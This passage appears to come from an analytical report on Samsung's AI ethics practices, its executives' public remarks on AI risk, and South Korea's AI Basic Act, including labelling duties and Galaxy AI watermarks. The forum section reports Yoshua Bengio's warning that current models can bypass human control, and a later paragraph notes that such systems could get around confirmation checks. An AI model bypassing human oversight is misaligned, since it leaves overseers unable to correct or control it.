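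The Frontier AI Safety Commitments allow Samsung to keep some red-team findings secret, and it has good reason to, since describing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. But Samsung could disclose how many reviews it conducts and how many models developers had to retrain without helping attackers. Readers could then see whether the reviews lead to changes.

In a short summary dated 1 January 2026, Samsung (2026) says it trains its generative AI on publicly available, licensed, purchased and synthetic data. The summary doesn't cover AI that other companies provide. It describes the data for Samsung's generative AI in general, so it reveals much less than a data card for each dataset would.

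LG AI Research has published a separate report on how it applies its principles. According to LG AI Research's *"Accountability Report on AI Ethics" Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress*, the first edition came out in January 2024, and the company planned to publish one every year. LG's reviewers look for ethical problems in each selected project, rank them by potential risk and by how hard they are to solve, and finally check that the team has dealt with them. The report includes examples of reviewed projects, including one on customer consultations, and a staff survey in which the most common reason for following AI ethics was to fulfil social responsibilities.

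LG's report is the company's own account, and LG chose which projects to review and which to present. A survey answer about social responsibility is also weak evidence of what employees do under a deadline. But the report does show the process applied to real projects. The closest equivalent in Samsung's material is the account of Bixby, which explains how the company handles sensitive words but gives no example of a review that found a problem the developers then fixed.

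## What Samsung's leaders say about AI risk and regulation

When Samsung's leaders discuss AI risks in public, they talk mostly about misuse, privacy, security and users' trust. A guest speaker gave the clearest warning at a Samsung event about AI escaping human control. Samsung Electronics has no known public position on the AI Basic Act, although the law has been in force since 22 January 2026 and covers many of the company's products.

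### Lee Jae-yong at the AI Seoul Summit

Chairman Lee Jae-yong addressed the AI Seoul Summit online on 21 May 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit* quotes him as saying, "It is most important to responsibly utilize the advantages of AI technology." He called for a global discussion of how to minimise misuse and maximise the benefits.

The newspaper's account includes no example of misuse and no proposal for a specific rule. Lee, the chairman, spent much of the speech on Samsung's contributions, such as low-power chips and training for young people, which he linked to reducing technological inequality between and within countries. Samsung agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the same day, and these are far more specific about severe risks than Lee was.

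### The Samsung AI Forum in 2025

Jun Young-hyun opened the company's annual AI forum on 15 September 2025. Samsung's press release (2025) quotes him on developing technologies "that make AI more intuitive and seamless". The Asia Business Daily's *Younghyun Jeon* (2025), which spells his name differently, reports that he described technologies that make AI quick and easy to apply at work. He names no risk in either account. Neither does Paul Cheun, then chief technology officer of the DX Division, who promised users "tangible benefits" from AI agents.

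Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, gave the keynote lecture that day. He warned that today's models can bypass human control and that people can misuse them. He presented as a safeguard Scientist AI, a model meant to give truthful answers based on verified facts instead of imitating or pleasing people.

Samsung was willing to publicise Bengio's warning in its own press release. Inviting him to speak doesn't show that the company agrees with him, though, and neither account records a reply from a Samsung executive. Roh Tae-moon's published message that day was about AI adoption. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics 'Two-Top' AI in the Forefront* (2025) sums it up as "90% of Work with AI".

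### Trust and security at CES 2026

Samsung held a panel on security and privacy in Las Vegas on 6 January 2026. The company's speaker was Shin Baik, a group head in its AI Platform Center, well below the CEOs in rank. "Trust in AI starts with security that's proven, not promised," he said, according to Samsung (2026). He also argued that users need visible signs of control rather than "black box" systems.

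Baik was talking about Knox, Samsung's device security platform. His standard is also a good one for AI ethics. Samsung does not yet meet it there, because it publishes its promises but not its test results.

Amy Webb, who heads the Future Today Strategy Group, doubted that trust affects sales much. "People aren't paying for trust," she told the panel, arguing that they pay for convenience. If she is right, Samsung would lose few customers by neglecting its AI principles, and legal duties would matter more. Another guest, the former OpenAI executive Zack Kass, said misinformation and misuse were real problems but expected technology to help counter them.

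### Roh Tae-moon on devices that know their user

Roh set out his views at greater length on 8 July 2026 in *AI Doesn't Need to Outthink You. It Needs to Understand You* (Roh, 2026). He argues that AI is starting to act on people's behalf and must know them first. He says Samsung's phones, watches, televisions and appliances can together supply that knowledge. For instance, a watch that tracks its owner's sleep could help shape the next day's schedule.

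This plan makes privacy harder to protect, because the assistant becomes more useful as it learns more about its owner. Roh responds that "the most personal data stays on the device" and that Knox protects data passing between devices. He does not say which data counts as most personal. At CES, Samsung had described keeping data local "whenever possible" and using the cloud when a task needs more speed or scale.

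Roh also wrote that people must "remain in control". The Korean version is firmer than the English. Financial News' *"나를 가장 잘 아는 AI가 중요"* (2026) quotes him as writing that the final decision must always remain with people, and that Samsung should take responsibility for making AI work safely and as users wish. Samsung's AI ethics principles contain no such promise of human control, so Roh went further than company policy. However, his editorial promoted an upcoming product launch, and customers could not enforce anything in it.

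| Risk | Samsung speakers who raised it | Guests who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Lee Jae-yong | Bengio, Kass |
| Unequal access to technology | Lee Jae-yong | None |
| Privacy | Baik, Roh | Miller |
| Security | Baik, Roh | Miller |
| Loss of trust | Baik, Roh | Miller |
| Users losing control of their own AI | Baik, Roh | Miller |
| Advanced AI escaping human control | None | Bengio |
| Biased or discriminatory results | None | None |

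Miller is Allie K. Miller, the CEO of Open Machine, who spoke at the CES panel.

Roh and Bengio mean different things by control. Roh's rule would have a phone's assistant ask the owner before buying a plane ticket, for example. Bengio worries about systems that find a way around such checks, and a confirmation button does little to stop those.

The leaders' reported remarks do not mention bias, which is surprising because fairness is the first of Samsung's three principles and its testers check models for bias. The press accounts only summarize Lee's and Jun's speeches, so either man may have said more. Executives also seldom discuss catastrophes at product launches. Their silence on a risk is therefore weak evidence that they dismiss it, but it means the public does not know what they think Samsung should do about it.

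### What the AI Basic Act requires of a device maker

Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer at the Korean firm Yoon & Yang, explains in a guide for businesses that the Act covers both companies that develop AI and companies that build someone else's AI into their products. Samsung does both, since it develops its own models and has used Google's for some features of Galaxy AI, its AI tools for phones and tablets.

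Article 31, on transparency, affects Samsung's phones most. It contains three duties:

- **Advance notice.** The company must tell users beforehand that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI.
- **A label on the output.** The company must mark what generative AI produces. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it can use a label that people can perceive, or one that only machines can read together with a notice in text or speech.
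- **A clear sign on realistic content.** Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a further duty for sound, images and video that people would find difficult to distinguish from human-made content. For deepfakes, Shin & Kim state that users must be able to recognise the label clearly.

A company is exempt from some or all of the notice and labelling duties if the use of AI is obvious, for example from the product's name, or if the company uses the AI only for its internal business. On 27 January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT issued revised guidelines on Article 31 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*, 2026).

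High-impact AI is a narrower category, limited to systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in an area on a statutory list. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten areas, including medical devices, transport, and decisions on jobs and loans. The government can add others by decree.

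Samsung makes medical equipment, so an AI feature that helps doctors read scans could well qualify as high-impact AI, while a photo editor almost certainly would not. A watch that monitors sleep is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the watch legally counts as a medical device and how serious its errors could be. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, says people can reasonably differ over what a significant effect is, and he wants binding rules to settle it (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

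Samsung has to check whether a system is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the ministry to confirm this. If the system is high-impact, the duties in Article 34 apply, and Article 35 covers impact assessment. Lee Kwang-wook says the practical questions are whether the company can explain a decision, whether the system is biased against particular groups, and whether people can supervise it properly. Samsung already lists tools for assessing effects on fundamental rights, which should help.

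The Act may not apply to an AI program that Samsung's personnel department builds to rank job applicants. Hiring is on the list, but Lee Kwang-wook notes that using AI for internal work does not by itself make a company an AI business under the Act.

Article 32 adds safety duties for "high-performance" AI, which the law identifies by a computing threshold. On-device models are unlikely to reach that threshold, but a larger model on Samsung's servers might.

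The Act also encourages companies to set up their own AI ethics committees, termed "self-regulatory" under Article 28 in the Ministry of Science and ICT's official English list of articles (2026). Samsung had described its own council by November 2024, two months before the Act was enacted.

### Fines, the grace period and amendments

According to Shin & Kim, a company can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to give advance notice, but failing to label its output leads to an order to correct the problem. PetaPixel's *South Korea’s Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that companies can also receive the same fine, about $20,400, for labelling breaches. Both accounts would be right if the authorities can fine a company that ignores the order.

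The 30 million won fine alone would hardly deter Samsung, which earned that much about every two seconds in the third quarter of 2026. An order to change the software on millions of phones would be more expensive and more embarrassing.

The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before companies face the fine, which could end as early as 22 January 2027. It also said it would investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The lack of a penalty against Samsung so far is therefore almost no evidence that its products comply.

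Parliament has amended the Act, though mainly on other subjects. The first amendment, passed on 30 December 2025, dealt with public institutions, the public sector's use of AI and access for vulnerable groups (MLex, 2025). Some of its provisions took effect on 21 July 2026, including one under which public bodies consider AI products first when buying (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년*, 2026). In October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported an amendment that requires the sharing of AI training data from government projects.

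Bills still before parliament in August would affect Samsung more directly. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine bills from a period of about six weeks. One, from Kim Hyun and 11 other lawmakers, would require companies to define in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This would make part of what Roh wrote about control a legal duty. Two more concern labels on AI output and would affect edited photographs.

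### Samsung's position on the Act

Samsung Electronics does not appear to have publicly supported, opposed or criticised the AI Basic Act, in Korean or in English. It may have given its views to the ministry or lawmakers in meetings or written submissions that newspapers did not report. Lee Jae-yong called for global discussion before the Act was finalised, and he did not say whether he wanted binding law.

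Other companies have been more outspoken. PetaPixel, citing The Guardian, reports that Korean startups consider the disclosure and labelling rules excessive and fear they will slow innovation. Officials reply that 80 to 90 percent of the Act promotes the industry. Many businesses simply want to know what the rules mean. 조 reports that by September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI.

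The startups' complaints are not evidence of Samsung's view. A company with a large compliance department can absorb the cost of labelling more easily than a startup can, and might even benefit if the rules slow down smaller competitors. But it might equally dislike having to change its software for one market. Samsung's public statements don't show which is closer to its view.

### A photo edited with Galaxy AI

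If a customer in Seoul uses Galaxy AI to remove a stranger from a photo and fill the gap with generated scenery, then sends the result to a friend, Samsung has the duties under Article 31 because it offers the feature, even if another company supplied the model. The customer has no duties under that article. 문 (2026), reporting on a seminar at Yoon & Yang, cites the lawyer Jeong Ho-seon as explaining that the labelling duty does not extend to mere users.

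Samsung could tell users in advance, on the editing screen, that AI is being used, and the name "Galaxy AI" might already make this obvious. But a friend who is shown the picture sees only the picture, so what they can learn about the use of AI depends on two kinds of label.

Samsung Electronics says its Sketch to Image tool places a visible watermark on the picture when the user saves it, to show that AI generated the image. Viewers need no special software to see the mark, but the user can crop it out.

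The second is Content Credentials, a record inside the image file of its origin and editing history, based on the industry standard C2PA. Samsung introduced it with the Galaxy S25 phones. SamMobile (2025) reported in August that an update was bringing it to all Samsung phones and tablets with the One UI 7 software. The friend can learn much more from this record than from a watermark if they think to look and have a compatible tool, but the record is also easy to remove.

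In September 2026, Samsung extended its AI labels to text by adding an "AI watermark" to its note-taking app. Mishra (2026), in *Samsung Notes now labels text created with Galaxy AI*, found that the app notifies the user about the AI editing without placing a mark over the words. This kind of label may not carry over if the user copies the text into an email.

The visible watermark on AI-edited pictures could soon become optional. In *Samsung could let you turn off the AI watermark on edited photos*, Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) report finding a setting called "Show visible AI watermark" in the code of a test version of One UI 9.5. Users who switch it off would see a warning that they are responsible for obeying any labelling laws. Gangwar and AssembleDebug expect the embedded record to remain. The code is unfinished, and Samsung may never release the setting.

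If Samsung did release it in Korea, the warning could not shift the company's duty to the customer. The switch might still be lawful for many pictures, because the guidelines let a company rely on a machine-readable label if it also tells the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI generated the content. A cartoon made from a sketch could qualify.

The holiday photo is a harder case because it looks real. If it counts as a deepfake, Samsung would need a label that people can clearly recognise, not just an embedded record. Of the two pending bills on labels, Kim Woo-young's would exempt simple editing help, such as generating a background or correcting colours, which might cover the beach. Ahn Cheol-soo's would require developers to add the machine-readable label and service providers to add one that users can see, which would make it hard to defend a switch that hides the visible mark.

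Samsung therefore has the technical means to comply with the labelling duty and uses them in at least some features. This does not show that every Galaxy AI feature complies, especially for realistic images.

The labels are even weaker evidence of what Samsung thinks of the law. Galaxy AI wallpapers carried a small logo when the features launched in early 2024, and Samsung enlarged it later that year, according to 9to5Google's *Samsung’s new text-filled Galaxy AI watermark is bigger on wallpapers and images*. Both steps came before the Act was enacted in January 2025, and Samsung may have taken them because of its transparency principle, foreign rules or the practice of other phone makers. An option to turn the logo off would be just as ambiguous, since Samsung could add one simply because customers dislike logos on their photos.
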